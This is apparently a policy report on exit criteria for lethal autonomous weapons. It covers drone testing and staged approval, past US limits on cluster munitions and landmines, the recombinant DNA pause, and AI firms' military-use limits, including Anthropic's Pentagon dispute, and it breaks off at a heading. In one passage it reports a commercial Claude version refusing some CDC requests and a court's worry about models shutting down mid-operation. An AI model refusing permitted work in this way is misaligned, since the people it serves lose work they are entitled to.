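| The drone spares friendly vehicles, including models that both sides use | Exercises with friendly units | The army and the test office |
| It breaks off if people appear beside a target or the crew surrenders | Staged scenes with actors | The test office |
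| It stays inside the strip and stops on time when jammed | Flights with jammed and false navigation signals | The test office |
| The training data did not include the test scenes | Training records | The developer |
| Each drone carries the software that passed | A digital fingerprint check before launch | The army, with spot checks by the test office |

To call the strip "cleared", the army has to show that people have actually left. An evacuation order is not evidence that everyone still there is a lawful target, because a civilian who ignores it remains a civilian.

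Splitting the main claim greatly reduces the number of trials needed to test it. Suppose surveillance fails to clear the strip on at most 1 in 50 missions, and the drone wrongly attacks on at most 1 in 100 of the missions where a civilian vehicle remains. Together these limit wrongful attacks to 1 in 5,000 missions. To show both limits with 95% confidence overall, testers would need 183 surveillance exercises and 368 drone trials without a failure, or 551 in total. Testing the whole mission directly would take almost 15,000 trials without a failure.

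The shortcut works only if the drone trials use the right vehicles. Surveillance will mostly miss vehicles that are small or parked under trees, and the drone may find those hard to recognize too. If testers used buses on an open road, they could get a reassuring result that is little evidence of how the drone would perform on the vehicles it would meet in use.

#### Staged release

The certifier would approve the drone one stage at a time.

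| Stage | What the drone may do | What it needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Fly unarmed and log what it would have attacked | Error rates over real traffic that match the test results |
| Approval | Attack only after a person approves each target | 300 proposals in a row that reviewers confirm were lawful |
| Supervision | Attack by itself while a person with a working link can stop it | 300 attacks with no wrongful attack and no stop that prevented one |
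| No supervision | Attack by itself for up to 20 minutes, with or without a link | Approval expires after 500 attacks or a year, whichever comes first |

When a supervisor stops a drone's wrongful attack, the certifier should still count it as a failure by the drone. Otherwise an alert supervisor would make the drone look ready to work without one.

The recording stage should take place over busy roads as well as the cleared strip. Even 300 perfect attacks in an empty area would show very little about whether the drone spares civilian trucks, because it would hardly meet any. They would also only put an upper limit of about 1% on the overall rate of wrongful attacks. The stages check whether the test results hold in real operations, but they can't replace the tests.

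#### Events that would restore the restriction

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A wrongful attack, or one that a supervisor barely prevented | Every drone with the same software returns to the approval stage until investigators find the cause |
| A civilian in the strip after the army declared it clear | No unsupervised flights there until the army corrects its surveillance |
| New recognition software, a new camera or a new type of target | The drone returns to testing and the recording stage |
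| A move to another region or season | The same, unless the safety case already covers it |
| A decoy or disguise that makes the drone attack the wrong thing | Supervision only, until a new test shows that the fix works |
| No usable record of what the drone hit in more than 1 in 10 attacks | Supervision only, until the army can assess its strikes again |

One wrongful attack wouldn't prove that the certifier had been wrong, because even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 39% chance of at least one in 500 attacks. The fleet should still stop, because the cause may be a flaw that every drone shares. Three wrongful attacks in 500 would be much stronger evidence of the certifier's error, since at that rate three or more would happen only about 1.4% of the time. The certifier could then withdraw its approval altogether, even if investigators had an explanation for each attack.

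These consequences should take effect automatically. After the first 737 MAX crash, officials had to decide to ground the plane, and they waited. If the drone's approval lapses automatically, the certifier doesn't need the courage to revoke it in the middle of a war, and a commander who wants it back has to persuade the certifier to restore it.

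## Whether earlier conditional weapons rules have held

A good exit criterion is useless if the government drops it when it becomes inconvenient. The United States has tried conditional rules for cluster munitions and landmines, and biologists tried one for genetic engineering. Those cases offer some evidence about when such rules last.

### Why promises are hard to keep

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government may later have good reason to break a promise it was right to make. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to build on a floodplain announces that it will never pay for flood defenses there. But once people have built houses there, the best policy is to protect them, and people who foresee this will build. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

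The same can happen with weapons. Suppose an army announces that it will give up an unreliable bomb in ten years, partly to make its own offices and suppliers develop a better one. By the end of the ten years, the announcement has had whatever effect it will have on them. If there is still no better bomb, giving up the old one would only weaken the army, so the army has a reason to keep it. Suppliers who expect this have less reason to hurry.

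Thomas Schelling described a remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which is to give up the ability to change your mind. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy will believe its threat to stand and fight. Governments can rarely do anything so final, because they can repeal laws and leave treaties, but they can make a promise harder to break. A government will probably keep a promise as long as breaking it would be worse for the government than keeping it. Putting the promise into law adds to the consequences of breaking it, and a good substitute for the forbidden weapon means the government gives up less by keeping it.

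*The Gold Standard as a Rule* (Bordo and Kydland, 1995) argues that an exception can help a rule survive. An absolute rule may do so much harm in an emergency that a government abandons it for good. Britain stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed at the old price in 1821. Such suspensions did little lasting damage to trust because people expected the old rule to return after the war. But a condition may also weaken a promise, because whoever made the promise can declare the condition met or say that circumstances have changed. Outsiders can't tell whether a weapon has become "reliable enough" as easily as they could tell that the war had ended.

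### The 1% rule for cluster munitions

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some fail to explode on landing and can kill people decades later. In June 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates barred US forces from using, after 2018, any cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2023) calls the requirement "unwaiverable". Until the deadline, senior regional commanders could approve less reliable ones.

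The Pentagon's 2008 cluster munitions policy is the closest precedent for an exit criterion based on reliability, because it had a number, a date and a test, though no outside judge. The State Department's *Q&A on New DoD Cluster Munitions Policy* (2008), a cable to American embassies, explained that each military service would verify its own failure rate, including after real use. It also said the ten-year wait was necessary because the military could not give up these weapons until it had suitable replacements. The rule set a firm date, but the reason for that date depended on the Pentagon having replacements, which it might not have in time.

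Proving the 1% failure rate should have been fairly easy. If failures were independent, 299 bomblets that all exploded would be enough by the formula for clean trials, and a single M26 rocket carries 644. Making the test realistic was harder, because mud, trees and damage during dispersal can all stop a bomblet from exploding. The Congressional Research Service reports that some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists often found 10% to 30%.

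#### The deadline disappears

On November 30, 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy, 13 months before the limit on use was due to take effect. He cited adversaries' new capabilities and several years of budgets that had "under-invested in replacement systems". His policy sets no new deadline. Commanders may use the old munitions in extreme situations, and the Pentagon will remove them only when it has enough replacements.

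Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, defended the change as a stopgap that avoided a "self-imposed capability gap". He also said it kept much of the 2008 policy, which is partly right, since new purchases still have to meet the 1% limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger. But the change removed the limit on use, which would have protected civilians from the existing stockpile. The Pentagon now decides for itself when it has enough replacements, so it can keep using the old weapons for as long as it fails to buy them.

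The deadline had some effect. In December 2008 the Army decided to stop buying a rocket warhead whose bomblets failed up to 5% of the time, and it later bought alternatives. Its replacement artillery shells took much longer. According to Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*, the Pentagon awarded an Israeli state-owned company a contract worth up to $829.1 million for a new cluster shell, the XM1208, in September 2025, almost seven years after the old deadline had passed.

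#### The limit on transfers

Since fiscal 2008, Congress has set a similar limit in annual spending laws, allowing transfers abroad only of cluster munitions that meet the 1% standard. Later versions apply the standard "across the range of intended operational environments". In July 2023, President Biden nevertheless sent cluster shells to Ukraine. The Pentagon put their failure rate at under 2.35%, based on five tests between 1998 and 2020. Even if the tests reflected battlefield conditions, a rate under 2.35% did not show that the shells met the 1% limit.

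Biden used a separate law that lets a president provide aid "without regard to any provision" of the laws that would otherwise block it, if the aid is important to US security. The administration had to notify Congress and explain its reasons. The House voted 276 to 147 against forbidding the transfer. Basmaci and Chappell count at least seven such waivers under Biden. The law therefore made the decision more public than Shanahan's memo had, but did not stop the transfers.

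Biden had serious reasons for the transfer. Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells and had asked for cluster munitions to use on its own territory, where Russia had already fired them on a large scale. Ukraine also promised not to use them in cities and to record where it fired them. Someone who thinks the transfer was justified can still conclude that the 1% limit was dropped when it became hard to keep.

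The quantities may soon grow. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists 2,524 rockets and 47,000 artillery shells of American design in a planned transfer. Together they contain about 10.1 million bomblets. A failure rate at the 1% limit would leave about 100,000 of them unexploded, and the 10% to 30% rates that clearance specialists often find would leave between one and three million. The State Department told Congress in August that it was prepared to authorize the transfer. Congress did not formally object within the 15 days it had to do so, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*.

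Human Rights Watch's *US Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression* (2026) says that American forces had not used cluster munitions since 2009 and attributes this partly to the stigma around them. Another likely reason is that the United States spent most of those years fighting insurgents, who seldom gather in the large formations these weapons are best at destroying. Israel, the United States or both have since reportedly used them in Iran, but Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a summary of an annual monitoring report, says that nobody could verify those reports.

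#### The treaty the United States did not join

Three weeks before Gates signed his policy, other governments agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans nearly all of these weapons. It now has 112 full members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008. Handicap International reports that 42 members have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 179 million bomblets.

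The Convention on Cluster Munitions has a far better record than the American policy, but the comparison is too favorable to the treaty because countries that expected to need cluster munitions, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, never joined. Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, became the first member to leave in March 2025.

The treaty also has an exemption that could help anyone writing an exit criterion. It allows munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, detects and attacks a single target, and has electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Inspectors can check most of this by examining the weapon, without agreeing on a failure rate. The German SMArt 155 shell qualifies, although its two submunitions search for vehicles on their own and the exemption sets no limit on how often they pick the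 wrong one.

### The landmine pledge

The 1998 US pledge on landmines set a date and a condition, but no numerical threshold for meeting the condition. President Clinton did not sign the 1997 Ottawa convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits antipersonnel mines (mines that explode when a person touches or comes near them). *U.S. Pledges to Sign APL Ban; Lists Conditions to Be Met First* (Leklem, 1998) reports that the administration promised Senator Patrick Leahy that the United States would sign by 2006 if it could develop "suitable alternatives" to these mines and to systems that mix them with antivehicle mines.

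Accounts of the condition differ. Leklem says the alternatives had to be developed, the Federation of American Scientists' *Humanitarian Demining* says they had to be identified, and Human Rights Watch says they had to be identified and fielded. Years can pass between identifying a replacement and giving it to troops, so the United States could have met one version of the condition long before another. The pledge also did not make anyone outside the government responsible for deciding which alternatives were suitable.

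Clinton weakened the pledge further by certifying to Congress that the search for alternatives would not be limited to ones the treaty allowed, according to Human Rights Watch. The Pentagon could therefore have found a good replacement that the treaty banned, leaving the United States still unable to join. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found a technical difficulty too: some replacements that seemed to comply with the treaty might be less humane than American mines that destroy themselves after a set time.

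#### What replaced the pledge

In 2004, President George W. Bush abandoned the goal of joining the Mine Ban Treaty. He promised instead that after 2010 the United States would no longer use persistent mines, which can stay dangerous indefinitely, against either people or vehicles. The US government text required every mine to destroy or deactivate itself.

President Obama moved back toward the treaty. The White House's *Changes to U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Policy* (2014) announced that the United States would acquire no more antipersonnel mines and was looking for a way to join. Later that year he barred their use outside the Korean Peninsula. Just Security noted at the time that the country had spent more than $1 billion over 20 years on systems that could count as alternatives. The lack of a "suitable" one after all that spending probably reflected the military's reluctance to give up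 mines as well as the difficulty of replacing them. But planners' worry about a North Korean invasion was reasonable.

President Trump canceled Obama's limits on landmines in January 2020. The White House said they could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". Biden restored the limits in June 2022 (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022, *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy*). In November 2024 he made an exception to his ban on transfers and approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine. A second batch followed twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*.

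Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the policy again on December 2, 2025, in a memo from the Department of War (2025). Regional commanders may now authorize mines anywhere in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances". Hegseth asked for a recommended permanent policy within 90 days, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. The rules on American use have changed direction four times since 2014, each time by executive decision alone.

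Bush's promise about persistent mines has held throughout. Hegseth's memo keeps it and requires every activated mine to destroy itself within 30 days, with a backup that deactivates it. No outside body enforced the promise, and for many types of mine it went further than the law required. But it was easy to keep because the military already had self-destructing mines. It has also had few hard tests, since the United States has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991.

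#### Members that left the mine treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty has come under more strain than the one on cluster munitions. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that five European states, all bordering Russia, left the treaty. Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not permit suspension and a country at war can't complete a withdrawal. The other members rejected the suspension but had no way to make Ukraine comply.

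These five countries withdrew once they felt threatened, but treaty law made leaving slower and more visible. A withdrawal takes six months, whereas Hegseth's memo took effect immediately, and the five governments had to defend their decision publicly.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate methods to stop the molecules from spreading. The first kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumors, into bacteria.

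Unlike the moratorium that Christof Heyns proposed for autonomous weapons, this one took effect, and no breach of it is known. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They still didn't know how dangerous the experiments were, so they relied on the second part of the condition. They recommended that work resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments stay off limits.

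The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory security and required specially weakened bacteria for riskier work. For one category, researchers had to show that no more than one in 100 million bacteria would pass on the new DNA outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent more than a year creating a strain that qualified.

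The NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke the guidelines. Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, lost grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. Among other breaches, a San Francisco team in 1977 used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the resulting material when the problem came to light.

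Obeying the guidelines could make research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed. Its competitors at Genentech and a California hospital succeeded by building the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not restrict. Researchers who wanted insulin therefore had a way to get it without breaking the rules.

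The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979. By then, experts had concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to become dangerous by accident, and NIH scientists had fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus without infecting them. Conditional restrictions should be lifted in this way, after experiments have addressed the original fear.

Critics objected that scientists who wanted to do the research had too much say over its safety, and that the Asilomar meeting had set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The NIH also funded much of the work it regulated, so it was independent of any one laboratory but not of biology as a whole. Outsiders did apply pressure. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents studied them, and Congress considered legislation.

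### What the rules that lasted had in common

Seven rules from these cases can be compared.

| Rule | Judge | Form and cost of breaking it | Substitute under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% limit on US use of cluster munitions | The services themselves | Policy; criticism | Too few | Dropped before it took effect |
| 1% limit on US transfers | The administration, with notice to Congress | Law with a way around it; public justification | Too few ordinary shells | Still law, but waived repeatedly |
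| Cluster munitions treaty | Other members | Treaty; condemnation, or six months' notice to leave | Varied | No confirmed use by members; one left |
| US pledge to join the mine treaty | The administration | Policy; criticism | None the Pentagon accepted | Abandoned |
| US ban on using persistent mines | The Pentagon | Policy; criticism | Self-destructing mines | Still in force |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Other members | Treaty; condemnation, or six months' notice to leave | Not enough for states near Russia | Five left; Ukraine declared a suspension |
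| Recombinant DNA guidelines | The NIH, for each laboratory | Funding rule; loss of grants | Weakened bacteria and other methods | Mostly obeyed, then relaxed on evidence |

Whether a rule held seems to have depended most on whether a substitute for the weapon was available. The ban on persistent mines lasted without an outside judge or a serious penalty, while the legal limit on cluster munition transfers gave way when ordinary shells ran short. Law and outside judges seem to have helped by making a breach slower or harder to hide. The one penalty that clearly fell on a particular person was Cline's loss of his grants, imposed by a body that did not work for him.

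Three cases can suggest this pattern but can't prove it. Two come from the same government, and the rules within each case influenced one another. Countries chose whether to join the treaties, so members may have complied because they had little use for the weapons. The biologists were not at war, and the danger they feared turned out to be small. If the mice had fallen ill, the pressure to resume might have tested the guidelines much harder.

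The cases also differ in what would happen if nobody met the condition. When the Pentagon failed to replace its cluster munitions and mines, it kept them, so the people responsible for finding replacements lost little by being slow. If the biologists had found no way to contain their bacteria, the pause would have continued, which gave those who most wanted to resume a reason to solve the problem. A restriction on lethal autonomy works like the biologists' pause, provided that officials can't simply waive it, because an army that wants the weapon has to produce the evidence.

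The substitute for a lethal autonomous weapon is a drone whose operator chooses each target, which works well until jamming cuts the link. The restriction is therefore most likely to fail where jamming is heaviest. Radio links that resist jamming, and guidance that takes over after an operator has picked the target, could do more to preserve the restriction than a firmer promise from a government or an AI company.

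## Whether AI companies' limits on military use have held

Three large American AI companies have publicly limited military use of their models. Google and OpenAI later loosened their limits. Anthropic kept its limit on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved its work to other suppliers.

### Google's pledge

Google's limit grew out of a dispute over Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone video with AI. In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised in *AI at Google: our principles* (2018) that the company would not build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". He said it would still work with armed forces in areas such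 as cybersecurity and training.

Google's pledge had no exit criterion, so no test result could have ended it. Google removed it anyway on February 4, 2025. In a blog post, two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. They did not argue that AI had become accurate enough for weapons. Google replaced the pledge with a promise of human oversight and respect for international law.

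Google's absolute promise therefore proved no harder to drop than a conditional one. Google had made the promise to the public, so it could withdraw it without anyone's agreement. Google's refusal didn't stop Maven either. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later took over much of the work, and by 2026 the system ran partly on Anthropic's Claude.

### OpenAI's ban and its Pentagon contract

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company then dropped that phrase but kept a ban on using its service to develop or use weapons. When The Intercept reported the change, OpenAI said some national security work fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA. By the end of 2024, it had agreed to work with Anduril on defenses against drones.

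On February 27, 2026, OpenAI reached a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes part of the contract and lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract language is narrower, allowing "all lawful purposes" and forbidding the models to direct autonomous weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

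How much the clause forbids depends entirely on other rules. Suppose the Pentagon's senior reviewers approved the drone that hunts armored vehicles to choose its own targets. If a commander's decision to release it satisfied Directive 3000.09, and no other rule required a person to control the attack, the clause would not stop an OpenAI model from directing the drone. The clause may therefore forbid little even under current policy.

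If the overdue revision of the directive dropped a requirement for human control over some type of weapon, the contractual limit on that type could disappear the same day, without OpenAI's agreement or any testing.

OpenAI says its contract guards against later changes because it refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the January 25, 2023 edition of the directive in a sentence about testing systems before deployment, but the sentence about human control has no date. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) compares the published language with Supreme Court precedent and a standard treatise on contracts, and concludes that OpenAI's reading appears to be incorrect. An unpublished clause could settle the matter in OpenAI's favor. Even then, the contract would lock in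 a policy that permits autonomous weapons.

OpenAI got firmer wording on its other main concern, surveillance. On March 2 it announced new language that rules out deliberately surveilling Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. It announced no such addition on weapons.

The contract also relies on technical safeguards. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a good argument for a drone that must keep searching for targets after jamming cuts its link, but a weaker one for a drone with a working link or for headquarters software that assigns targets to a whole fleet. OpenAI also runs filters that it can update, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government, so it has some chance of noticing a breach. Memorandum 11 prohibits unapproved changes to military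 AI, however, so it is uncertain how freely OpenAI can still change those filters.

OpenAI can terminate the contract if the government violates it. But a policy change that the clause allows would not be a violation, so the right to terminate gives little protection against such a change.

### Anthropic's contract and the Pentagon's demand

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relies mostly on facts that neither side disputes, states that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance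 after 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic's terms were only contractual. The company could not see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. It never withdrew its limit, but it could not have known whether the Pentagon was obeying it.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Six days later, Amodei sent the department a detailed explanation of his proposed guardrails, so he seems to have explained more to it in private than he did to the public in February.

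Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

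Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day.

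Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him that "we are very close here". The two sides may therefore have disagreed over only a few words. The fight that followed was expensive for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon had a weapon ready for Claude to control.

### Claude in Iran, and its replacement

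The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Trump's order. The phase-out allowed the military to keep using Claude, which reportedly helped to organize the first day's attacks. The military confirmed using advanced AI tools and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, this use did not break Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, even if Claude sped up the bombing campaign.

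By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Google was now a candidate to replace Anthropic, even though it had left Maven in 2018, a much broader refusal than Anthropic's.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He had a strong incentive to say this, and he gave no measurements.

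The BBC learned in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). About a week later, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing them had no operational impact (Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir supplies Maven, so Sankar should know, but he would be unlikely to say publicly if it had got worse.

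The change took about seven months, in the middle of a war. That should discourage anyone who wants companies to restrain the military, because Claude was the only frontier model the Pentagon had been relying on for classified work, and no other supplier is likely to be harder to replace. Michael now calls relying on one model a mistake. With several suppliers in place, the next refusal will have less effect.

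### The two court cases

Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law at issue | A procurement law for sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
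| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and Trump's order for the time being | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memo dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government could not show how the company would do that. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

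The appeals court in Washington found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Training can make a model refuse requests even if the company has no remote access to it. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But the military used a different version, and Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers about that version's performance. A buyer worried about refusals can also test for them before relying on a model, as the Pentagon did with each new version of Claude.

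Neither case is clearly over. After the August ruling, Michigan Public reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) that the government would probably fight the ruling. In the Washington case, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 for a rehearing, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

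There is no public sign of settlement talks either. A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in September after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised doubts about it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Other parts of the government have been friendlier. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using the model.

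Even if Anthropic won in both courts, the Pentagon would not have to accept its limit. Judge Lin noted that nobody disputes that the department is free to choose another supplier. The lawsuits are about whether the government may punish a company for refusing, and they will not decide whether AI may choose targets.

### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, so nearly all the loss it claims must come from other customers, some of whom presumably feared losing their own military contracts. In April the Washington court called the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

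The United States mainly faced criticism when it broke its rules on cluster munitions and landmines, whereas Anthropic was heavily penalized for keeping a rule. That gives every other supplier a reason not to try the same thing. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

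As far as anyone outside the Pentagon knows, Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could still use another company's model or a small image-recognition program in them. Nobody settled the disagreement with evidence. Anthropic said its model was too unreliable, and Hegseth changed suppliers instead of testing that claim. If the replacements are no more reliable than Claude, the danger Amodei described remains, under contracts that may do less to prevent it.

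The refusal may have had indirect benefits. It turned a clause in a procurement contract into a subject of national debate, and OpenAI probably faced more questions about its own wording as a result. These effects are hard to measure, but they would have been larger if Anthropic had published a standard that others could adopt.

### The commitment Anthropic dropped

On February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic dropped a separate commitment, in place since 2023, not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safety measures for them, even if that meant pausing alone. The new policy replaced this with published safety goals and regular risk reports. The company kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

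Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If the most careful company paused and the others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft and worried that without a fixed trigger, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm. Critics can add that competition was easy to foresee in 2023. A promise to pause unilaterally matters only when others keep going, so Anthropic gave it up in the situation it was meant for.

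Kaplan's argument applies equally to weapons. If OpenAI or xAI will supply the Pentagon anyway, Anthropic's refusal spares few people and loses it a customer. Yet in the same week, Anthropic accepted this reasoning about pausing and rejected it about weapons. One possible explanation is that a long pause could have ended the company, while the military was one customer among many. Another is that a company may feel responsible for its own product and refuse to let it kill the wrong people, even if someone else's product will. A pause, by contrast, has little value unless it makes the world safer.

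Either explanation makes the weapons limit look sturdier than the promise to pause, but not permanent. The limit has turned out to cost Anthropic far more than one contract, and the company will soon have public shareholders who may ask what they are getting for it. Nobody has written down what would trigger a change to the limit, which is a weakness the old pause policy was designed to avoid.

### The objection to a private veto

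Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in the Washington case, makes a more careful version of this argument. Its attorney Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he argues that it can't reasonably become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

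Michael's best example is a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because an officer whose ship is under attack should not have to wait for an executive to answer the phone.

Most of the other evidence for a veto is weak. Michael also complained that Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in an operation. This turned out to be one executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in the terms from the start, before the military came to depend on Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

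A better answer to Thayer is that refusing to sell a product is different from controlling what the buyer does. A manufacturer that says its truck can't safely tow more than three tons isn't setting transport policy, and an army that needs to tow five can buy another truck. Anthropic's reliability claim is similar, but its fear of a drone army is different because a company has no special authority over how a democracy controls force. The company's case is strongest when it describes what its model can't do and publishes the evidence.

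The objection that elected officials should decide is also compatible with limits, since Congress could set a stricter rule than any company has.

### Ways to make the limits stronger

#### Published criteria

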